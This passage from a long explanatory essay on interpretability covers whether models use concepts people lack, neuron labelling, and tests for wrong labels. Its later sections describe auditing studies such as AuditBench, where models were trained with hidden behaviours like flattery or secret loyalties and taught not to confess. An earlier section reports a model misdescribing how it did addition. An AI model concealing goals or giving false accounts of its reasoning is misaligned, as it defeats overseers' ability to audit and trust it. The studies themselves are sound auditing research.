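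The 90% or more of variation outside the J-space may still be describable in human concepts. "Spanish" and "line length" are ordinary concepts, and the model can use both without going through its word directions. An analysis with sparse autoencoders found that much of this variation consists of low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. Results from natural language autoencoders also suggest that it is partly describable, since their descriptions explain 60–80% of the variation in activations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 90%, because a reconstructor can fill in whatever usually accompanies the things a description mentions. These findings don't settle whether the variation outside the J-space also includes distinctions that people have no concept for.

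The J-lens can also miss concepts that affect the model's words. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two words. The lens can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model relates them. At some positions its top words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they haven't recognised.

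## Whether models use concepts that people lack

At some positions the J-lens returns words that make no sense to researchers, and a sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained. These gaps may contain machine concepts, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but that have no adequate human counterpart. They may also contain ordinary concepts that nobody has recognised yet. A distinction that a model uses can be:

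- familiar, so that people already have a word for it, such as "wheel" or "refusal";
- nameable after study, like the unit that a program described as "cradle or bus or fire escape" until a person noticed that all three have vertical rails;
- describable only at great length, so that people can state it correctly but have no useful summary of it;
- beyond human concepts, so that no description, however long, would let a person grasp it.

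The lack of a name for a distinction is weak evidence that it is beyond human concepts. Until someone has studied the distinction, nobody can tell whether a short name, a long description or neither will fit it. People who write about alien machine concepts still often rely on such examples.

### Arithmetic that researchers have worked out

The best test cases are small networks whose computation researchers have reconstructed almost completely. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network, built like a language model, that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock add in the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so 9 + 5 is 2.

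The network placed each number on a circle and recorded its position as a sine and a cosine. It then combined the positions with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which amounts to rotating by one angle and then by the other. Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a handful of values of k. On the 12-hour clock, k = 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, a score of 1, but it gives the wrong answer 3 a score of 0.87. Adding k = 5 raises the score for 2 to 2 and lowers the score for 3 to 0, and no wrong answer now scores above 1. When the researchers removed the few frequencies that the network used, its answers collapsed. Removing all the others did no harm.

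People don't use trigonometry to add, and a list of concepts written in advance to explain addition would probably have included "carry" and "remainder" but not "cosine". Yet the model's method uses only school trigonometry, so people could name it once they had studied it.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose three signs that a structure in a language model is a machine concept: researchers can find it reliably, changing it changes what the model does, and human descriptions of it stay weak or unstable. The circles in Nanda and colleagues' network would have shown all three signs before the team recognised the trigonometry. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Structures with these signs are a reasonable place to start looking, but the lack of a good description so far doesn't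 show that one is impossible.

Descriptions can also be unstable because people can describe the same thing well in several ways. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned to combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and the network had to find the single shuffle with the same effect as two others in a row. They concluded that the network represented each shuffle as a matrix, which is a table of numbers, and multiplied the matrices. In the simplest version, a 1 in the third row and first column means the first card moves to third place. To score a candidate answer, the network in effect undoes that shuffle after the two others and counts how many cards are back where they started, which is all five only for the right answer.

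In 2024, Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same task and disputed the earlier claim that the networks multiply matrices. They argued that the units track sets of shuffles called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place. Later that year, Wu and colleagues described structure that both teams had missed and combined parts of the two accounts.

The accounts are hard to tell apart because they overlap. For example, one entry in the simplest matrix records whether a shuffle moves the first card to third place. Every label that experts proposed came from mathematics more than a century old, although an observer who saw only that they kept changing the label might have suspected a concept that people lack.

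Large models can also use methods that people don't expect. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated that the sum was near 92, while another calculated that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens.

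The model's explanation that it "carried the one" imposed a human concept on its computation. But "estimate the total, look up the last digit and combine the two" also uses human concepts, and it fits the evidence much better, although some details could be wrong because the researchers again worked with a substitute network. Using human concepts therefore did not make the model's explanation wrong. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to do addition in some other way.

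### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

People can do the arithmetic examples themselves, so a system that outperforms everyone is a better test of the limits of human understanding. In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move came from some general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

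They also describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Earlier researchers had found counterparts of human concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that were new to people, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. The grandmasters studied positions along with AlphaZero's choices, without a verbal explanation of the concept, and then did better on new positions that involved the same concept.

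Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". The experiment is evidence that a model can use distinctions that the best human players lacked, and that people can learn at least some of them, although it included only four people. It was very unlikely to find an unteachable concept, because Schut and colleagues kept only those that another network could learn.

The grandmasters' better moves don't show that they could put what they had learned into words, since people can use a distinction long before anyone names it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that having a word for something is different from having a representation of it. Russian has different basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses "blue" for both, but English speakers can still see the difference.

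### Why some researchers expect machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and machines don't share. They would give a unit that seems to track sentiment a name such as "sentiment-M", M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They compare this with the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, which can be explained in English but takes too many words to explain every time.

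They also tried this in practice by adding new words to a language model. A language model converts each word in a prompt into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained the numbers for the new words on examples of preferred responses, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word stood for a human concept of response length, and putting it in a prompt made the model follow the length constraint. Another stood for a human concept of variety and made the answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and its effect on the answers gave the researchers some evidence of what that concept is.

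This shows that a new word can help people control a model, but not that the word refers to something people lack a concept for, since length and variety are both familiar. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they expect useful new words to refer to things just beyond what people currently understand. Much of their argument is therefore about concepts that people could name after study, or that would take too long to describe each time.

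Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an alien concept more strictly, as one that matters to the model's computation and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, even with effort and good explanations. AlphaZero's teachable concepts would not qualify. They argue that interpretability might be fundamentally flawed as a project if alien concepts accounted for a large share of a model's computation.

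Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful alternative the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. They compare the idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But they don't define the class, and they present the principle as a conjecture for others to prove or refute.

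Pierucci and colleagues go furthest, and they give a range of hypothetical examples. The easiest to describe is a feature that makes distant words in a text share a certain letter. They grant that people could describe this completely, so by the strict definition it isn't a machine concept. Another feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. The phrase "an expectation that later proves wrong" roughly describes all four, but the model might group them by something more precise. The hardest to describe are structures spread over many layers that researchers could identify only by their effects.

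They also imagine moving a model's activations step by step from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". Any two lists of numbers have a midpoint, so this one would matter only if the model used the region around it in a stable way that affected its behaviour. These examples clarify the idea, but none is a finding about an existing model.

### More possible distinctions than descriptions

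Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the space of possible distinctions is larger than the space of human descriptions. In outline:

1. At a given point in its computation, a network is in some internal state, which is a list of activations.
2. A distinction divides the possible states into those that have a property and those that don't. Any set of states therefore defines a possible distinction.
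3. If a network has infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many sets of states. Not even an endless list could include all of them.
4. Every description in words, formulas or computer code is a finite string of symbols, and an endless list could include every finite string.
5. There are therefore more possible distinctions than descriptions, so some distinctions have no description.

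Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and anyone could in principle describe a distinction by listing every state that belongs to it. Pierucci and colleagues therefore make the weaker claim that, for real networks, many such descriptions would be impossibly long.

Ten neurons that can only be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. These states can be divided into two sets in 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways. But there are only about 10¹⁴³ strings of up to 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and nearly all of them are gibberish. So even in a network this small, almost none of the possible distinctions among states can be described in 100 characters or fewer.

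But the same calculation applies to ten light switches, which have no concepts. Most of the sets it counts are arbitrary collections of states that there is no reason for any system to treat alike. Pierucci and colleagues agree, and count a distinction as a representation only if the model tracks it reliably and uses it. They say that which distinctions a trained model uses is an empirical question.

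The argument also counts the wrong kind of description. A model's weights and code are a finite string of symbols, so any distinction the model draws as it computes an answer has a finite description, such as "the states in which this unit exceeds 0.7". Such a distinction can't be one of those that step 5 leaves undescribed. The argument doesn't address whether a description helps a person understand the distinction, which is what matters for explanations.

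### What the tools were built to find

Pierucci and colleagues' other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that the many familiar concepts in the literature are not an unbiased count of what models contain. Most interpretability research starts with a concept that people already have, such as truth, refusal or sentiment, and looks for it in the model. Even methods that don't need a list of concepts usually get credit when people or language models can give their output a coherent label. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens, and suggest that researchers may have been looking in the wrong places.

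This is a good reason not to infer from published successes that models use only human concepts. But it doesn't give an example of a concept that people lack, and a biased search could miss ordinary concepts as well as alien ones. Researchers have often been able to describe the unexpected things they found in image classifiers easily, such as the blue padding around aeroplane pictures. Those cases are a biased sample too, though, since people are more likely to write about a strange finding once they have made sense of it.

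A search that started from the model would be more informative if researchers recorded their failures. They could choose structures by their effect on the output, spend the same effort on each, and report how many they still could not adequately describe. More work or a better idea would probably explain most of these, as happened with the shuffling networks, but a large group that remained unexplained after every attempt would be better evidence that models use concepts people lack than a single unexplained unit.

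### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. A model predicts what someone will write about a divorce or a football match better if it distinguishes the things that the writer distinguishes. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should produce a large overlap with human concepts. The overlap need not be complete, because models also predict text better if they track patterns that writers don't notice in their own work, such as traces of their native language.

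Models that learn separately may also come to represent the world in similar ways. According to Huh and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues summarise, more capable models tend towards a shared representation of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent similarity disappeared once they corrected for the size of the models. The remaining similarity was in which concepts the models place close together. Two models may both place "wolf" near "dog", for example, but arrange animals, vehicles and emotions differently overall.

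Models may share a concept that people lack. For example, separate image classifiers can learn the same patterns even when those patterns are nearly invisible to people. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason why people and machines might use similar concepts. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting how it will push on a piston takes only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If the world can be summarized this way, any system that learns to predict it efficiently should find similar summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the hypothesis in 2023 and found that several of its key claims lacked theoretical support. The hypothesis is also more plausible for concepts of things in the world,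 such as gases and dogs, than for those a language model uses to keep track of its own computation.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to arrange molecules on a map of odours, and use it to show that a model can organise a domain that ordinary language describes poorly. But distances on the map match how similar the odours smell to people, and the map also predicts the responses of distantly related animals. The model seems to have found distinctions that people and other animals perceive, even though people have few words for them.

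### The neuron findings of 2026

Until recently, many researchers thought it was hopeless to interpret individual neurons in language models because each responded to many unrelated things. Cammarata started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job.

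On this account, many apparently unrelated responses developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained versions of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network with the "floppy ear" detector, using a better architecture. When the size and training data stayed the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and didn't seem to pack unrelated things together.

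Shone and Dunlap (2026) found support for parts of this view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

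In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and neurons did about as well as SAE items. They also found small groups of neurons that represented steps in unspoken reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

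These findings make it less likely that most of a model's neurons represent distinctions beyond human concepts, but they don't rule out such distinctions elsewhere in the model. Each layer of a language model reads from a shared running activation and adds its own results to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features together in that running activation but not in the neurons. If so, the running activation may be harder to interpret than the neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, regrets that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the methods work on their closed models, but thinks at least some of the results are likely to transfer.

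### Whether one job means the right name

A neuron can have a single function and still be mislabeled. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the output both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at the prompts, but its effect on the output is the same for both, and a familiar name describes it.

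Cammarata describes a similar mistake with a neuron for the *Titanic*. Some of its activations looked unrelated to the ship, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text. Both mistakes made the neurons seem stranger than they were, so a bad label can hide a human concept as well as wrongly impose one.

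Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested labels more directly on another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The descriptions also helped the researchers write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

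These are good results, but comparison with random text is too easy a test to catch many wrong labels. Suppose a neuron activates when any word for a boat is about to appear, and its label is "the *Titanic*". If the passages that activate it most are about the *Titanic*, the label will score well, because random passages rarely mention ships. Testing the label on passages about ferries and passages about the *Titanic*'s dinner menu would reveal the error. Predicting how strong each activation is makes a better test, although it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations have most of the effect on the output and are the easiest to describe.

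A neuron with "one main job" can also differ considerably from the human concept. A neuron that agrees with people about typical cars but treats unusual vehicles differently would still count as a car neuron. Hewitt and colleagues expect even apparently shared concepts to differ in this way. The neuron studies don't refute this expectation, because a label can predict typical cases well and fail on unusual ones.

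Even if every neuron could be given a familiar name, a complete explanation of an answer could still be far too long for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

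The meaning of a direction in a model's activations can depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two directions each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. The effect of a direction at one strength may therefore not justify giving it a permanent name. Hewitt designed these directions to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often such directions occur naturally.

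Some interpretability researchers assume that a complete catalogue of a model's features, each with a simple meaning, would explain everything the model does. Critics call this the strong feature hypothesis and doubt that there is only one way to divide the world into simple concepts. A model might have one feature for dogs, a separate one for each breed, or a few features that combine to represent any breed. Researchers could list all of these in a large enough catalogue without learning which the model uses.

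A feature may also have a role only inside the computation. Many computer programs contain a counter that records how many times a step has run. If a language model had one, someone who looked only at the text that activated it might find no pattern and suspect a concept that people lack, although anyone who understood the procedure would recognise it as a counter.

Sometimes there may be no feature to name. A chess program can choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the chosen move led to better positions. No single unit inside the program needs to represent that reason. We can still explain the choice well in ordinary words by saying that the program looked ahead and this move turned out better.

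## How to detect a wrongly imposed category

An explanation can go wrong in several ways, and a test that catches one kind of error can easily miss another.

| Error | Example | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy concept gets the credit | "Ears" when the model uses fur | Change the ears and keep the fur, then do the reverse | Cues that no edit can separate |
| The label is too narrow | "Bullring" for sports grounds in general | Precision: check everything that activates the feature | Things missing from the test pictures |
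| The label is too broad | "Wheel" for a feature that responds only to bicycle wheels | Recall: check whether examples of the label activate the feature | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Any network would show the pattern | Single-word features in an untrained language model | Run the method on a copy with random weights | Wrong names in the trained model |
| A large part remains unexplained | The explanation implies 35% for "dog" and the model gives 98% | Predict the output from the explanation alone | Wrong names for the right directions |

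### Scoring a label in both directions

Suppose a feature in an image model is active on 1,000 pictures from a large collection. Someone looks at the 50 pictures that activate it most, finds that 48 show wheels, and calls the feature "wheel". But only 300 of the 1,000 pictures show wheels, and the feature is inactive on 2,000 of the collection's 2,300 pictures of wheels.

Precision is how often a picture that activates the feature fits the label, and recall is how often a picture that fits the label activates the feature.

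precision in the top 50 = 48/50 = 96%

precision overall = 300/1,000 = 30%

recall = 300/2,300 = 13%

The label "wheel" is too narrow, because the feature also responds to 700 pictures without wheels, hence the low overall precision. It is also too broad, because the feature is inactive on 2,000 pictures with wheels, hence the low recall. If most of the 700 pictures show clock faces or sliced oranges, and most of the missed wheels have solid hubcaps, "lines radiating from the centre of a circle" would be a better label.

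The original label still has some use. If the collection has 100,000 pictures, 2.3% of them show wheels, so a picture that activates the feature is 13 times as likely as an average one to show a wheel. The label also fits strong activations well, and those may have most of the effect on the output, as Tigges and colleagues found for neurons in a language model. But anyone who took an inactive feature to mean that a picture had no wheel would miss 87% of the pictures with wheels.

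*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL for both kinds of error. Roughly 1,700 descriptions, the top 0.6%, had scored at least 0.8 in the original project, and the study sampled 300 of these. The neurons were active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted their descriptions. In the wheel example's terms, recall was 64% and precision was 50%, though the paper swaps the two terms. A language model wrote many of the test phrases to fit the descriptions, so the figures could differ for ordinary text.

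The original scores came from ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages mentions it is about 0.5%, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

Some descriptions are too vague to score. One of GPT-4's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to".

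Low recall can also come from how sparse autoencoders work. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes features for "math" that are inactive on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature is active instead. "Math" may be a natural name for such a feature, but someone who used the feature to find mathematical text would miss the algebra.

Precision and recall measure when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested that effect separately. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, replacing the values of the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as doing the same to random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked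 the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the method could detect an effect when there was one. Descriptions of neurons in newer models have done better on other tests.

### Changing the concept and keeping the rest

To find out whether a named concept is a proxy, researchers have to break its correlation with other features. They first change only the concept, then hold it fixed and change the features that usually accompany it. As a control, they also need to make a change of similar size to something that shouldn't matter.

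Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "Labrador" score of 10. Replacing the floppy ears with pointed ones, covered in the same fur, lowers the score to 9.5. Changing the fur but keeping the ears lowers it to 4. As a control, altering a patch of the background lowers it to 9.5. The ears matter no more than the background patch, so the explanation should cite the fur. Changing the ears and fur together checks whether either cue alone is enough to keep the score high.

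Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated much of this for text classifiers. They used a standard collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the word "never" appears, the odds that the label is "contradiction" are almost three times as high. A language model proposed many such cues, each written as a short program that identifies exactly which examples contain it. Another model rewrote examples to remove a cue without changing how the two sentences were related, and a third checked the result.

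The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, relied on six. RoBERTa did not use the cues for "contradiction" that BERT used. An audit that looked only at correlations in the data would have produced the same result for both models. On a sentiment task, the method found no cues that the model relied on, so the method can return a negative result.

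These counts are less precise than they look, for two reasons. First, a cue counts if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount, even if the answer stays the same. Second, when an example contained several cues, the rewriting model usually tried to remove them all at once, so an effect credited to one cue may have come from another.

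*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) studies a language model that predicts whether an immune receptor will bind to a target, using reports from five software tools. The auditors remove the kind of text they suspect the model relies on, such as one tool's numbers. As a control, they separately remove another kind of text. They infer reliance only if performance drops a lot after the targeted removal and stays stable after the control.

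The same approach can explain a single mistake. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a case in which the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program for generating random numbers. The program's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Renaming them didn't change the arithmetic, so the original names must have caused most of the errors.

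Edits this clean aren't always possible. A dog with its ears erased may look so unlike the training pictures that the model fails for that reason, rather than because the ears are missing. Shuffled tiles caused the same problem in the suppression experiment. A control edit helps only if it makes the picture look about as strange as erasing the ears does. Language models can also change their output after trivial rewording. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" for no apparent reason, and they filter out such cases.

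Some concepts are also hard to separate. Removing "not" from a sentence usually changes its meaning, so the correct answer changes along with the cue. If two concepts occur together in every possible input, a label naming either one leads to the same predictions. The difficult cases are those where one concept could occur without the other, but nobody knows how to edit an input to separate them.

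### Testing a rival label

For example, a feature labelled "reasoning" might respond only to phrases that tend to appear in step-by-step reasoning.

An average score can hide how much worse one label is than another. Suppose two labels for a feature, "reasoning" and "phrases typical of reasoning", make the same correct prediction on 950 of 1,000 passages and disagree on the other 50. If "phrases typical of reasoning" is right on 45 of those 50, it scores 99.5% overall. "Reasoning" still scores 95.5%, even though it is right on only 10% of the passages where the labels disagree. A fair test therefore needs many inputs on which the labels disagree.

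Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, made such inputs for features from several open models. In each setting, they chose the 100 features that best separated worked solutions and other reasoning from ordinary web text, a common way to find "reasoning features". They then took a few of the words that activate each feature most strongly and inserted them into web text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made 45% to 90% of the features noticeably more active. Those figures include small effects, and in the main experiments 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

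The researchers examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. A language model guessed what each feature detected, then wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. The model found such counterexamples for all 248 features, and the researchers classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

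This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for features chosen in this way, but the test is strict. The search could stop after three counterexamples of each kind, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any simplified explanation will have some counterexamples. It would help to run the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as "digit", and count how many pass. Ma and colleagues also note that a model could spread reasoning over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

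The rival labels that fit better here were also human concepts. "Let's break down" is easier to define than "reasoning", but people missed it because they started with the more interesting word.

### Planting a shortcut and seeing who finds it

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular mistake. To test whether explanations reveal mistakes that nobody suspects, researchers train a model to use a shortcut and check whether a tool, or a person using it, finds the shortcut.

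In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Heatmaps from most of the 15 explanation methods they tested put much of their weight on the background.

The researchers then had 54 people act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They looked at pictures, the model's answers and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. Across the three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture,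 but some recommended the model anyway.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested shortcuts that users had no reason to suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each set to a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue only if adding it to pictures from other classes changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time. A model counted as normal only if this figure was below 10%.

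When a model relied on a tag in hand X-rays, its heatmaps for tagged X-rays resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also resembled that map, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a bright patch over the tag was weak evidence that the model used it. A user who looked only at X-rays without tags couldn't find the tag this way, since a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the picture.

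TCAV, which tests concepts chosen by the user, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, TCAV's scores for the faulty model and the normal one did not differ significantly. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, and neither did TCAV, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

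In the 2022 study, the researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
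| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led the typical participant to reject the faulty model. Heatmaps and TCAV lowered its median rating by a point compared with the normal model, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only TCAV brought the rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such tools can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but aren't reliable for discovering an unknown one.

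*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help even when the shortcut is unknown. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, did not suspect that the blue padding around aeroplane pictures was a shortcut until they grouped their heatmaps. Methods that discover concepts without a predefined list could also help. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find a tag but not a blur, because it can cut out only the tag as a separate piece of the picture.

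### Planted behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and could submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if one was right.

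The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some of the easier models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. Sometimes a tool produced relevant evidence, but the investigator ignored it, could not separate it from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. The human testers in 2020 had a similar problem with heatmaps.

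Results like these depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to favour Italian food, mention submarines or treat false claims about baking cakes as true. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each produced a given behaviour about equally often. Tools for reading activations still did much better on models trained with some methods than with others. They often did worst when the researchers had mixed the behaviour into the model's original training or trained the model on another model's answers. A tool may therefore detect a planted behaviour only because that behaviour was easy to see.

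Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour that they had not planted. An investigating model searched real conversations for examples, such as the mistake about the random-number program, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change the behaviour. Claude could read the conversation and, in some trials, also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied.

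They suggest that the same tools had worked on planted behaviours because a planted secret tends to appear in the activations but not in the conversation, so it stands out. A natural cause is usually already in the conversation. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

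The experiment didn't allow the tools to change activations, because that would have come close to running the edit itself. It also covered only causes that a prompt edit can test, whereas auditors most need these tools when no such edit exists. But people have little reason to trust a tool in those cases if it doesn't help in the ones they can check.

Tests with planted flaws can also reveal false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited 32 medical prediction models using only their predictions. It found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported did not hold up when the researchers checked them. Counting only the planted flaws would have overstated the auditor's accuracy.

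### Isolating a structure before naming it

Most of these tests start with a label and look for cases where it is wrong. Researchers can also start with a part of the model that affects the output, measure its effects, and only then name it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small example. A model answering a question about the colour of grass had two active features that both looked like "green", judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers then looked at the later features that each one influenced. The feature with no effect was connected to features for the numerical codes programmers use for colours. This suggested a narrower label, which they tested by asking the model for the code for green. Suppressing that feature changed the answer to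 the code for blue.

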